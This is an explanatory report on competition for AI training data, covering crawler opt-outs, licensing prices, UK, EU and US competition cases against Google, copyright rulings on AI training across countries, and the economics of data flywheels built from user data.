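The entry doesn't stop a crawler from copying the page. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* adds that existing robots.txt rules, even a ban on all crawlers, would not count as a refusal under the draft. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, told Digiday that the companies were using their combined influence to impose a standard that nobody had reviewed. The draft also does nothing about developers who decide not to take part.

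### What licences cost

Reddit's deal with Google, at about $60 million a year, is one of the largest with a known price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also list OpenAI's agreements with News Corp, worth more than $250 million over five years, and with the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, worth $16 million a year. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title, split equally with the author. Independent musicians received €0.30 to €2 a track, and video footage sold for $1 to $4 a minute. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. In December 2026, Digiday's *Media Briefing* reported that Apple was paying publishers for content in its Siri assistant. Most contracts are private, and the published prices may not be typical.

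Most licences are non-exclusive, though Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat News Corp's as an exception. But a non-exclusive licence can still keep other developers out if the site blocks their crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found sites, particularly news outlets, that blocked the popular AI crawlers except one belonging to a company with a licence. Competitors could still negotiate, but until they paid they would be shut out as if the deal were exclusive.

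Suppose a new developer wanted three of these licences and 10,000 books at the HarperCollins rate.

| Licence | First year | Each later year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | $60 million | $60 million |
| News Corp | $50 million | $50 million |
| Dotdash Meredith | $16 million | $16 million |
| 10,000 books at $5,000 each | $50 million | none |
| Total | $176 million | $126 million |

The licences would cost $680 million over five years. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend less than 2% of that revenue on the first year's licences, while a startup with $200 million would spend 88%. The cost doesn't depend on how many customers the buyer has, so in a later year it would be $126 per customer for a developer with a million customers and $1.26 for one with 100 million.

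Very large companies negotiated these prices, so a startup might pay less, or it might do without some of the licences. But the example also understates the startup's difficulties. News Corp took part of its payment as credits for using OpenAI's models. These credits cost OpenAI less than cash, and a startup with no established product could hardly offer the same. If the News Corp licence is exclusive, the startup can't buy it at all.

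### Why a search engine gets better access

Website owners have long let search engines copy their pages because search engines send them visitors. *Towards an Agent-First Web* cites Cloudflare figures from mid-2025 showing that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor the company sent back, OpenAI's crawler 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. A publisher that blocks Anthropic therefore loses almost no readers, while one that blocks Google may lose a large share of them, especially in Britain, where Google handles more than 90% of searches, according to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026).

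A search company can use the same crawler visit for both search and AI. *terms.txt* reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots with more than one use, so a rule meant to stop training can also remove a site from search results. Lee and Becker argue that this gives established search companies an unfair advantage and tempts newcomers to disguise their crawlers.

Since 2023, website owners have been able to keep their pages out of training for Google's Gemini models, without affecting their search results, by adding an entry called Google-Extended to robots.txt. The entry doesn't cover AI Overviews (the generated summaries above Google's search results) or AI Mode (its chatbot-style search). Both use grounding, in which the model receives passages from the search index while it answers. Until 2026, owners who opted out of AI Overviews also lost the normal text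 previews in search results, as Southern (2026) explains in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*. Although grounding isn't training, it gives Google's AI products recent articles that a competitor without a search engine would have to crawl or license.

### The competition cases

In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on it. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed in June 2026, requires Google to let publishers, meaning anyone who puts content on the web, withhold content it collected for search from both training and grounding. It also bars Google from ranking publishers lower if they do. The CMA expected this to make competition between Google and its AI competitors fairer.

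Some publishers asked the CMA to go further and make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could see what each visit was for and block one without the other. Google called this an extreme remedy. The CMA rejected it because duplicate crawling would cost much more than better controls, both for Google and, collectively across the sites it indexes, for publishers. Google's other crawlers offered little guidance on the cost because they are so much smaller than Googlebot, its main crawler, which made up about half of all web crawling in May 2025. The Knight-Georgetown Institute had predicted in *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) that the CMA's proposals would "fail to promote fair dealing", though the CMA later extended the publisher rule to more kinds of training.

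Google opened its new opt-out to sites worldwide on 31 August 2026 and must add page-by-page controls by 3 March 2027, according to Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*. Publishers have been slow to use it. They cannot leave AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode, and they lacked figures on how many readers either feature sent them until Google released click data in December.

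Early figures on clicks from Google's AI features are mixed. IBTimes Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports a check of ten sites, in which users clicked on 2.7% of the links they saw in AI features and 7.1% in ordinary search. Google says that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features get a higher click rate there than from search overall. Southern's *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (2026) describes a site that opted out as a test and estimated that the features had supplied 21% of its clicks. Four people told Digiday that even low click rates would not persuade them to opt out, because competitors would take their place. If most publishers reason this way, the right to refuse will give them little leverage to demand payment.

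The European Commission opened its own investigation of Google on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google used publishers' articles for AI answers without paying them or letting them refuse, and whether it trained models on YouTube videos on unfair terms. TRT World's *EU launches an antitrust probe into Google's data use for AI* quotes the Commission as saying that creators cannot refuse to let Google train on their YouTube videos, while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from doing so. The YouTube question bears more directly on control of training data than the British case does, because Google owns YouTube and sets its rules.

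The European Publishers Council filed a complaint against Google with the European Commission in February 2026, and five French publisher groups added theirs over AI Overviews in October. The case is still open and has no deadline. The Commission could impose binding changes or fines of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). In August, a French press association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). The EU ordered Google in July to share search data with rivals (Euronews, 2026, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*).

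### Who loses when sites block crawlers

Publishers answer complaints about the closing web by arguing that openness let developers profit at their expense. Greatreporter's *European Publishers Council files formal antitrust complaint against Google over AI Overviews* (2026) reports the Council's claim that Google uses articles without permission or payment to write answers that keep readers on its own pages. According to the Council, some other developers have signed licences, but Google has largely avoided them because its control of search already gets it the content. The Council expects small, regional and specialist publishers to close first, which would eventually deprive AI systems of new journalism as well.

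Cloudflare's crawling figures support the complaint that AI developers send very few readers to the sites they crawl. Evidence that chatbots replace news reading is weaker. Longpre and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 were about news, although news sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens in C4's largest domains. The sample came from a service on a technical website, whose users may not be typical. Summaries placed above search results are also much closer substitutes for an article than a chatbot was in 2023.

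Newcomers can still download web text collected before most of the blocking began. The C4 dataset dates from April 2019, RefinedWeb's pages run to February 2023 and Dolma's to June 2023. This reduces the advantage that critics worry blocking gives to companies that crawled the web before owners objected. A private early crawl is useful mainly for pages that Common Crawl missed. Established developers also face blocks on new text, and OpenAI faces more than any other developer.

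Being unknown used to help a crawler avoid being blocked. Among sites that blocked at least one crawler in the 2024 audit, 91.5% blocked OpenAI and only about 52% blocked Cohere or Meta, probably because owners hadn't heard of the smaller crawlers or hadn't updated their lists. Default blocking removes this advantage because Cloudflare refuses crawlers it hasn't verified. A new developer has to identify itself and win approval before it can reach pages that an overlooked crawler could once have copied.

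Newcomers also depend more on Common Crawl than large developers, which can replace it with their own crawlers and licences. Of the sites in the audit that block crawlers, 83.4% block Common Crawl. Many owners did so to stop AI companies from taking its archive, but universities and nonprofits also use the archive, and more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite it.

Google is the best protected against publishers' refusals. The CMA expected that they would not make Google's AI significantly worse, partly because Google already had a very large index and could pay for whatever it lost.

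## Copyright law as part of the contest between countries

Blocking a crawler stops only developers who respect the block or cannot get around it. Copyright law determines whether a developer that already has a copy of a book or article may train a model on it. Each country sets its own copyright rules, so AI companies have begun to argue that these rules affect national strength.

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for an American AI plan. The company's vice president for global affairs wrote that if Chinese developers can use any data they like and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over" (Lehane, 2025).

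### OpenAI's "freedom to learn" argument

Lehane calls the ability to train on copyrighted works the "freedom to learn". The argument has four premises:

1. Access to more data, including copyrighted works, produces better models.
2. Chinese developers will train on those works whatever the law says, because the Chinese state backs its AI industry and is unlikely to respect foreign copyright.
3. American developers would lose access to the works if training on them were not fair use.
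4. The gap between the two countries' models would then be large enough to decide which country leads.

Lehane concludes that protecting American developers' right to train on copyrighted works is a matter of national security. Lehane also argues that strict rules would do little for authors, because Chinese developers probably have the same data already. Lehane calls China's benefit from other countries' stricter laws "copyright arbitrage", and asks the US government to intervene in important lawsuits and to stop other countries from imposing their rules on American AI companies.

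OpenAI had a direct financial interest in the answer. The Authors Guild and The New York Times had both sued it over training in 2023.

### What American courts have decided

Fair use lets people in the United States use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. Two of these questions decide most AI cases. Judges ask whether training puts the work to a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative use, and how far it cuts into sales or licensing of the original work.

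In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training a language model on books was fair use. He compared training to a person reading books, remembering their themes and style, and writing something new, according to *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), an article by the New York law firm Sher Tremonte. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had saved more than 7 million pirated books in a central library, and Alsup held that keeping this library was not fair use, because the copies displaced sales and Anthropic meant to hold them for unspecified future uses. He did not decide whether a developer may download a pirated book solely to train on it.

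Anthropic faced potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars at trial and settled for $1.5 billion. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a work before fees, which implies about 500,000 works. HarperCollins charged more for a licence, $5,000 a title, but the settlement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and gives Anthropic no right to keep using pirated copies. Buying 500,000 books at $20 a copy would have cost $10 million, plus the cost of scanning them.

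Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by 13 authors over its Llama models. Meta had also taken books from pirate sites, but Chhabria treated those downloads as a step in training and found fair use on the evidence available. He warned that this kind of copying will often be illegal, because a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones, which is known as market dilution. The plaintiffs lost because they had offered no meaningful evidence of this harm. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, notes that the passage on dilution was not needed for the decision and that neither side had briefed the issue. Sag, a law professor, has long argued that copying a work only to analyse it should be fair use.

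On 29 September 2026, in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it sided with Thomson Reuters, the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had built a search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Thomson Reuters had refused to license its content to ROSS, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). ROSS instead obtained thousands of question-and-answer memos that a third party had built from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law.

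The court found ROSS's use of Westlaw's headnotes "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS's tool did the same job as Westlaw and was meant to replace it. ROSS could have trained on the judges' opinions, which are free. The court also counted against ROSS the harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. In a footnote, it distinguished generative AI from ROSS's tool, which could only return passages from existing opinions. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* suggests that developers of generative models may therefore do better on the question of purpose, but could still lose on market harm.

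Courts disagree about whether lost licence fees count against fair use. Chhabria rejected the authors' claim that Meta's training had cost them licensing income, whereas the Third Circuit counted such a loss against ROSS. A market for training licences depends partly on developers needing permission, so a judge who treats lost fees as harm is close to assuming that training isn't fair use. National Law Review calls it an open question whether courts will count these losses against a highly transformative model.

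### Pending cases and the US government's position

The most closely watched case combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of The New York Times and the Authors Guild, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November but had not ruled. *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026) reports that on 4 December a federal appeals court in New York revived a separate claim by two media companies that OpenAI had removed copyright information from articles it used to train ChatGPT.

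In California, Universal Music and other publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At the second of two hearings in October, Judge Eumi Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" (Atkins, 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department took a side in the OpenAI case, as Lehane had suggested. In a filing that Stein is free to ignore, the department argued that training is highly transformative, that judges should assess it separately from what a model later produces, and that market dilution is a "deeply flawed" theory. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), a blog post with extracts from the filing, also describes a national security argument and a warning that licence fees would give the largest companies an "oligopoly on LLM training".

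The Justice Department's claim is weaker than OpenAI's. According to The Insider's *Минюст США поддержал обучение ИИ на защищенных авторским правом текстах*, a Russian-language news report, the department argued that paying for licenses would slow innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage, but said it was not claiming that paid licensing is an "existential threat" to American AI.

The US Copyright Office has been more cautious. It concluded in a May 2025 report that some training is fair use and some isn't, depending on the works, their source, the model's purpose and the available licences. The Trump administration tried to remove the head of the office soon afterwards, as Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026) recounts, but courts have let her stay while she challenges her removal.

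Congress has not passed a law on AI training and copyright. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes the TRAIN Act, a bipartisan bill that would let copyright holders see training records to check whether a developer had used their work. Other proposals would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to leave fair use to the courts, but to consider letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law.

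### What other countries allow

| Jurisdiction | What a developer may do | What it must pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Unsettled; two trial judges found that training on books was fair use | Nothing if the use is fair, damages if it isn't |
| Japan | Train on works, even commercially, unless this unreasonably harms the owner | Nothing |
| Singapore | Copy works for computational analysis, even commercially, with lawful access | Only the price of access |
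| European Union | Train on lawfully accessible works unless the owner opts out | Nothing without an opt-out, a negotiated licence after one |
| United Kingdom | Analyse works without permission only for non-commercial research | A negotiated licence for commercial training in Britain |
| India | Train under a provisional court ruling, while a compulsory licence remains a proposal | Nothing for now; under the proposal, a set payment |
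| China | Train on data from lawful sources without infringing intellectual property | No set price |

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, as amended in 2018, allows people to use a work when the purpose isn't to enjoy the ideas or feelings it expresses, which covers most training. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs treats training differently when it is intended to reproduce a particular creator's expression. Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act goes further in one respect, because contracts cannot override its exception. But the exception requires lawful access, so it wouldn't protect a developer who knowingly copied from an obvious pirate site.

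The EU's opt-out comes from a 2019 directive, which requires owners of online works to state their refusal in machine-readable form. Lehane complains that this makes access to data unpredictable, especially for small companies with limited budgets. In November 2025, a Munich court held that a model can infringe copyright by memorising song lyrics, according to Legal 500's *Can A Publisher Say No To AI?* (2026).

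Britain considered an opt-out like the EU's, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the existing law and required the government to report on the options. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled on Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes image generators. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. The judge held that the model itself was not an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's pictures. A developer could therefore avoid Britain's strict rules on training by training elsewhere.

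India has gone further than any of these countries in proposing a compulsory licence. In December 2025, a government committee proposed letting developers train on all lawfully accessed copyrighted works in India. Owners could not refuse, and a new central body would collect payments for them. Little has happened since public comments closed in February 2026. The committee has not met since June, and one member said that "the fizz has gone out" of the government's interest, according to Hindustan Times' *Government panel to study AI-copyright hasn’t met since June* (2026).

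On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from ANI, an Indian news agency that had sued the company. He found provisionally that storing articles for training was fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. ANI had no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue, and the copied passages it submitted as examples came from articles published after the models had finished training. Dalmia (2026) explains in *AI - LLM's Training* that ChatGPT had probably taken those passages from ANI's live website. ANI has appealed.

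China's law, as written, looks stricter than Japan's. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, and its Copyright Law has no specific exception for training. In early cases in 2024, courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou held AI services responsible for infringing images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, that the services had produced. Neither ruling required developers in general to license their training data.

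### Whether Chinese developers have freer access

OpenAI's claim about China is mainly about enforcement. Lehane infers that Chinese developers will have free access to copyrighted data from the state's support for important industries, but cites no cases. The inference is plausible because a foreign publisher would have to find out that a Chinese company had used its books, then win in a Chinese court or find assets it could seize elsewhere. Both steps would be difficult when a model's training data is secret.

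American developers have also taken copyrighted works without permission. Anthropic and Meta both used pirate libraries, which are equally easy to reach from the United States and China. The main difference so far is that Anthropic later had to pay $1.5 billion. Chinese developers may also get data that a Chinese platform or the state has assembled, but American companies cannot obtain that data, and American fair use wouldn't give them access to it.

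### How much a stricter American law would matter

A rule against training on copyrighted text would matter a great deal if it removed nearly all of the text. If American developers had to give up 90% of their tokens and Chinese developers gave up none, an American model with 70 billion parameters might train on 140 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, its loss would be about 0.10 higher. A larger model could not make up for this, because the model's limited size adds only about 0.08 to its loss. The developer could repeat its remaining text or generate more, but it would probably still fall behind.

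Obeying every website's terms of service, by contrast, would raise the loss by only about 0.018. The effect of a ban therefore depends largely on whether it would remove most of the text or whether developers could license what they needed.

Rights holders and developers disagree sharply about whether developers can license the training data they need. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in its brief to Stein that robust markets for training licences already exist. Sag replies that the licences reported in the news cover a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs. Collecting societies can handle millions of rights, as the music industry's ASCAP does, but Sag doesn't think any such system could handle billions. Both could be right about different material. Reddit, a newspaper group or a book publisher can sell a large collection in one contract. Nobody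 can negotiate with the owners of hundreds of millions of small websites, so a strict licensing rule would probably exclude most of their text.

Requiring American developers to pay for books and articles would hardly affect some of the most valuable training data. When a developer pays engineers to write graded programming tasks, it can obtain the rights in the same contract. American developers would therefore keep the gains from post-training, and US limits on chip exports to China would offset part of the disadvantage.

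OpenAI's argument therefore supports only the claim that American developers could lose a real advantage if the United States banned nearly all unlicensed training and China didn't enforce a similar ban. It doesn't show that paying for books and news would make the United States lose the AI race, and the Justice Department declined to make that claim even while supporting OpenAI.

### What a country gains from loose rules

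One developer's use of a text doesn't stop others from using it, so a permissive copyright law doesn't give a country text that others lack. Japan has had a broad copyright exception that covers AI training since 2019 and Singapore since 2021, yet the leading developers are still American and Chinese. An exception may remove a reason not to train in a country, but it doesn't supply chips, capital or researchers.

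The United States already has all three, so it has more to gain from permissive rules. American companies earn money from models trained on writing from around the world, while authors everywhere, many of them American, bear the cost of unpaid use. A country with many writers and few AI developers gains less from permissive rules. But if it bans unlicensed training at home, foreign companies can still train on its authors' work abroad, and its own developers face restrictions that their foreign competitors avoid.

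Such a country has more leverage if its rules apply where models are sold instead of where they are trained. The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models there to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. Recital 106, which explains the purpose of this requirement, extends it to training anywhere in the world, so that nobody can compete in Europe by using lower standards elsewhere. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) presents the recital as a direct answer to the American position. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own, so it isn't certain how far the obligation reaches.

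The Delhi court also rejected OpenAI's argument that it couldn't be sued in India because it had trained its models elsewhere. If courts in more large markets take this approach, developers would have to follow those markets' rules wherever they train their models, or stop selling in those markets. Chinese developers that want European customers would face the same choice, which weakens OpenAI's claim that copyright rules bind only democratic countries. It would be harder to enforce these rules on models that people can download for free.

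### How each rule affects concentration

The three private licences in the previous section would cost an estimated $126 million a year after the first year. The following comparison adds free use, a settlement as large as Anthropic's, and a compulsory licence at an illustrative rate of 1% of revenue. India has not adopted a rate.

| Rule | Startup with $200 million in yearly revenue | Company with $10 billion in yearly revenue |
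| --- | --- | --- |
| Free use | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compulsory licence at 1% of revenue | $2 million, or 1% | $100 million, or 1% |
| Three private licences | $126 million, or 63% | $126 million, or 1.3% |
| A $1.5 billion settlement | 7.5 years of revenue | 15% of one year's revenue |

Startup investors therefore have a strong case against private licensing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office in 2023 that requiring developers to pay for training data would cost them enormous sums and shut out startups, while the richest companies could afford it. The Justice Department made the same argument in its filing. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and OpenAI would also save money, but their financial interest doesn't make the argument about costs wrong.

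Damages depend on the number of works, so a startup that pirated 10,000 books would owe $30 million at Anthropic's rate, not $1.5 billion. It could also avoid the problem by buying its books, which Alsup allowed. Uncertainty is the greater danger for a startup, because it is less able than a large company to afford years of litigation to find out whether its use was fair.

The ROSS case shows how copyright can protect an established company from a newcomer. Thomson Reuters owned the headnotes, sold the dominant legal research product and refused ROSS a licence, and ROSS no longer operates. Several newer legal technology companies supported ROSS in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). But ROSS could have trained on the court opinions, which are free, and letting competitors copy any editorial work would reduce the reason to produce it.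 The case is a good reason to worry when a company refuses to license data to a competing developer, but a weaker reason to oppose novelists' copyright claims.

Rights holders argue that free use also concentrates power, by transferring value from many creators to a few AI companies. The New York Times said the government was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against creators, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*. The Times argues that developers can pay and still thrive, and that AI needs people to keep producing new work. Developers already pay for chips, electricity and engineers, so it is reasonable to ask why only writing should be free. Free use also doesn't guarantee small developers the same data as large ones, because a publisher can still put its text behind a login and sell access.

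A compulsory licence would partly address both complaints. Creators would be paid, and if the rate were a share of revenue, a startup would pay little until it had customers. No copyright owner could refuse to license a competitor or sell one developer exclusive training rights. A flat annual fee would remove most of the benefit to startups, since every developer would pay the same amount.

The scheme would also give considerable power to the body that sets the rate and divides the money. A rate that is too low would amount to free use, and one that is too high would push training to other countries. The body would also have to decide how much each work is worth, although developers often don't know how much any one document contributed to a model. India's proposal covers only works that a developer has accessed lawfully, so owners who lost the right to refuse training could still deny developers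 access to their works.

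## Data that companies collect from their own users

A company that runs a popular product can collect training data from its own users without crawling the web or licensing data. When someone rephrases a question to a chatbot or deletes a line of code that an assistant suggested, the company can see where its model went wrong. Rivals usually don't have access to this data.

### The feedback loop

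People in the industry call the process a data flywheel. It has four steps:

1. A product gains users.
2. The users leave interaction data.
3. The company trains its model on that data. In a coding assistant, for example, an accepted suggestion can serve as a demonstration of a good answer and a rejected one as a bad mark.
4. The better model attracts more users, who leave more data.

Data from a company's own users can improve its product, which attracts more users and so yields more data. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, the economists Hagiu and Wright argue that this loop usually protects a company much less than executives and investors assume. The loop resembles a network effect like that of telephones, which become more useful as more people get them. But each new subscriber improves a telephone network automatically, whereas a company has to learn something new from additional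 data and build that into the product. In *Data-enabled learning*, they conclude that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

*Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) separates two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, a company pools data from all its users, so one person's corrected spelling improves the next person's search. In within-user learning, the product adapts to one customer, like an assistant that learns how its owner writes. Within-user learning makes that customer reluctant to leave but gives the company no advantage with someone who has never used the product.

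*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models how firms compete when they learn in these ways. A firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve, how that curve differs from its rival's, how much data each firm has accumulated, and what customers believe. Beliefs matter because people often choose a product they expect to use for years. If they all expect the leader to pull further ahead, they join it, which puts it further ahead.

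### A worked example

The shape of the learning curve matters most when one firm starts with far more users. Suppose firm A has 100 million users and firm B has 10 million. Each trains only on the current year's data, and its product's quality, out of 100, is

quality = 100 × users / (users + h)

where h is the number of users at which the product reaches half its possible quality. A small h means that returns diminish quickly. Suppose also that the same 110 million people choose again every year, and that a product twice as good attracts four times as many of them.

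| | Quickly diminishing returns (h = 1 million) | Slowly diminishing returns (h = 100 million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality in year 1 | A 99, B 91 | A 50, B 9 |
| Users in year 2 | A 60 million, B 50 million | A 106 million, B 4 million |
| Users in year 3 | A 55 million, B 55 million | A 109.5 million, B 0.5 million |

If returns to user data diminish quickly, A's extra 90 million users add so little that its lead disappears within two years. If they diminish slowly, B is nearly out of the market by then.

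The result also depends on how strongly people react to quality. If a product twice as good attracted only twice as many users, B would grow to 17 million in year 2 even with slowly diminishing returns. Slowly diminishing returns therefore entrench a leader only if customers notice the difference in quality and can easily act on it.

The leader must also have data that rivals cannot buy. If B could buy records equivalent to another 90 million users, its product would immediately match A's. A must also turn new data into a better product before B finds another way to improve. Earlier research on learning by doing mostly treated experience as a way to cut costs. Hagiu and Wright (2020) point out in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* that products can now improve while customers are still using them, which speeds up the feedback loop between use and improvement.

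### When the customer does the learning

Many people use AI models through products made by other companies, called deployers. Cursor, for example, is a programming tool that combines models from several developers with its own instructions and software. A deployer learns how a model behaves, where it fails and how best to adapt it, but much of that knowledge may be useless with a different model.

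Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of lock-in in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using a two-period model. An established developer sets its fee and decides how much to publish to help the deployer, from documentation to downloadable parameters. A rival developer enters in the second period. The quality of the AI models stays fixed, so the loop works entirely through the deployer's experience.

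The best strategy for the established developer depends on how much the deployer learns:

- If it learns little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave.
- If it learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less, because published tools would also help the deployer adapt the rival's model.
- If it learns a great deal, the developer cuts its fee. The deployer then uses the model heavily and gains experience that makes leaving expensive.

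A developer can therefore charge a low fee to lock in deployers, so regulators shouldn't assume that a low fee means competition is healthy. Forcing the developer to publish everything can backfire. If it can no longer hope to keep the deployer, it has no reason to charge a low fee, and a higher fee may discourage people from building on the model at all.

Both the lock-in and this side effect weaken when deployers can transfer their experience to another model. Xu and colleagues work out the consequences but do not measure how easily the experience transfers. Cursor uses models from several developers, which suggests that at least some deployers can avoid depending on one.

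### What companies do with their users' data

*Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before it's Too Late* (Radsch, 2024) describes how the large platforms were using their users' data at the time. Google trained on data from Search and on public content such as reviews and videos. Meta used public Facebook and Instagram posts, Microsoft used content from its professional network LinkedIn, and X shared its users' data with Elon Musk's company xAI to train the Grok model. X also banned others from crawling its site without written permission, so it could keep the data from everyone else. Radsch works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

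YouTube users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute. If each second of video yields 30 tokens, as Radsch assumes, a year of uploads comes to about 28 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the 300 trillion tokens of useful public text that Epoch AI estimates exist. Radsch says YouTube would match that whole stock in less than a year, but mistakenly uses 300 billion tokens for the stock. Many of the videos also have little value as training data.

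Companies can change their terms after people have joined. In 2024, Meta, LinkedIn and X stopped training on European users' data because of EU privacy law, while users in the United States and Australia had weaker protection and sometimes no way to refuse. Meta later began training on public posts by adults in the EU, in May 2025, and LinkedIn began training on its European members' data that November. Both used people's data unless they opted out.

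OpenAI has trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations by default and has let users turn this off since April 2023. Anthropic originally did not train on consumer conversations unless users agreed or it had flagged a chat for safety review. In August 2025, it asked consumer users to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already set to allow it. It also began keeping data from people who allow training for five years instead of 30 days. Many people never change default settings, so a company can gain a large amount of data without forcing anyone to share it.

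Business customers get different terms. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on data that companies send through its API unless they opt in. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its business, government and education plans. Google and Microsoft make similar promises to companies that pay for their office software. Radsch counts data from cloud and business products as part of the platforms' advantage, but these promises keep much of it out of general training. That weakens the loop where it could be strongest, because public data lacks companies' internal work. Customers have little means of checking that developers keep these promises, though a developer that broke them would risk lawsuits and lost contracts.

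### What search engines reveal about returns to data

Search engines have learned from their users for longer than chatbots have, so they offer the best evidence on how much this data is worth. In the blog post *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Ted, a privacy consultant, describes searching for "grand prix", leaving without a click, and then searching for "grand prix attack", a chess opening. Ted left the first result after 1.5 seconds, spent 37.8 seconds on the second and finally stayed on a video. From this session, Google could learn that some people who type "grand prix" are looking for chess, that the first result wasn't much use, and that the video was a good result for such searches.

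The returns from collecting more user data diminish quickly for common search queries and slowly for rare ones. Google doesn't need data from hundreds of millions of people to learn the best answer to "capital of Switzerland", but about 15% of the queries it receives each day are ones it has never seen before. A search engine that handles 90% of queries well but fails on the rest may still lose its users.

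*Learning from Data and Network Effects* measured part of this effect in Yahoo's search engine. Results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer search histories for those people. But this doesn't show how much of Google's lead a rival could close by getting more data.

In the US government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that the company had illegally monopolised search, and that 13 months of its user data equalled more than 17 years of data from Microsoft's Bing. In his later decision on remedies, he called click and query data "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Google says it earned its position. *Google avoids breakup but faces new data sharing requirements*, from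 AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that if rivals need Google's data to compete, then Google's success must come from more than being the default on people's phones. Default status and data can both explain that success, because being the default brings Google more users, who generate more data.

These findings apply most directly to search inside a chatbot, where the model needs to find good pages. They are weaker evidence about whether chat logs make a model better at reasoning or programming. OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without a platform's store of user data, which suggests that newcomers did not need such data to get started. The two companies' own chat logs might still make it harder for the next newcomer to catch up.

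### The American order

In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with "qualified competitors". The interaction data includes which links people click and how long they hover over them. Google must also syndicate search results and text advertisements, which competitors can show their own users while they build their own systems. Mehta excluded advertising data from the sharing requirement and did not ban Google from paying for placement on phones and browsers. The final judgment came in December 2025, and a technical committee advises on details such as how often Google must share data and which competitors qualify.

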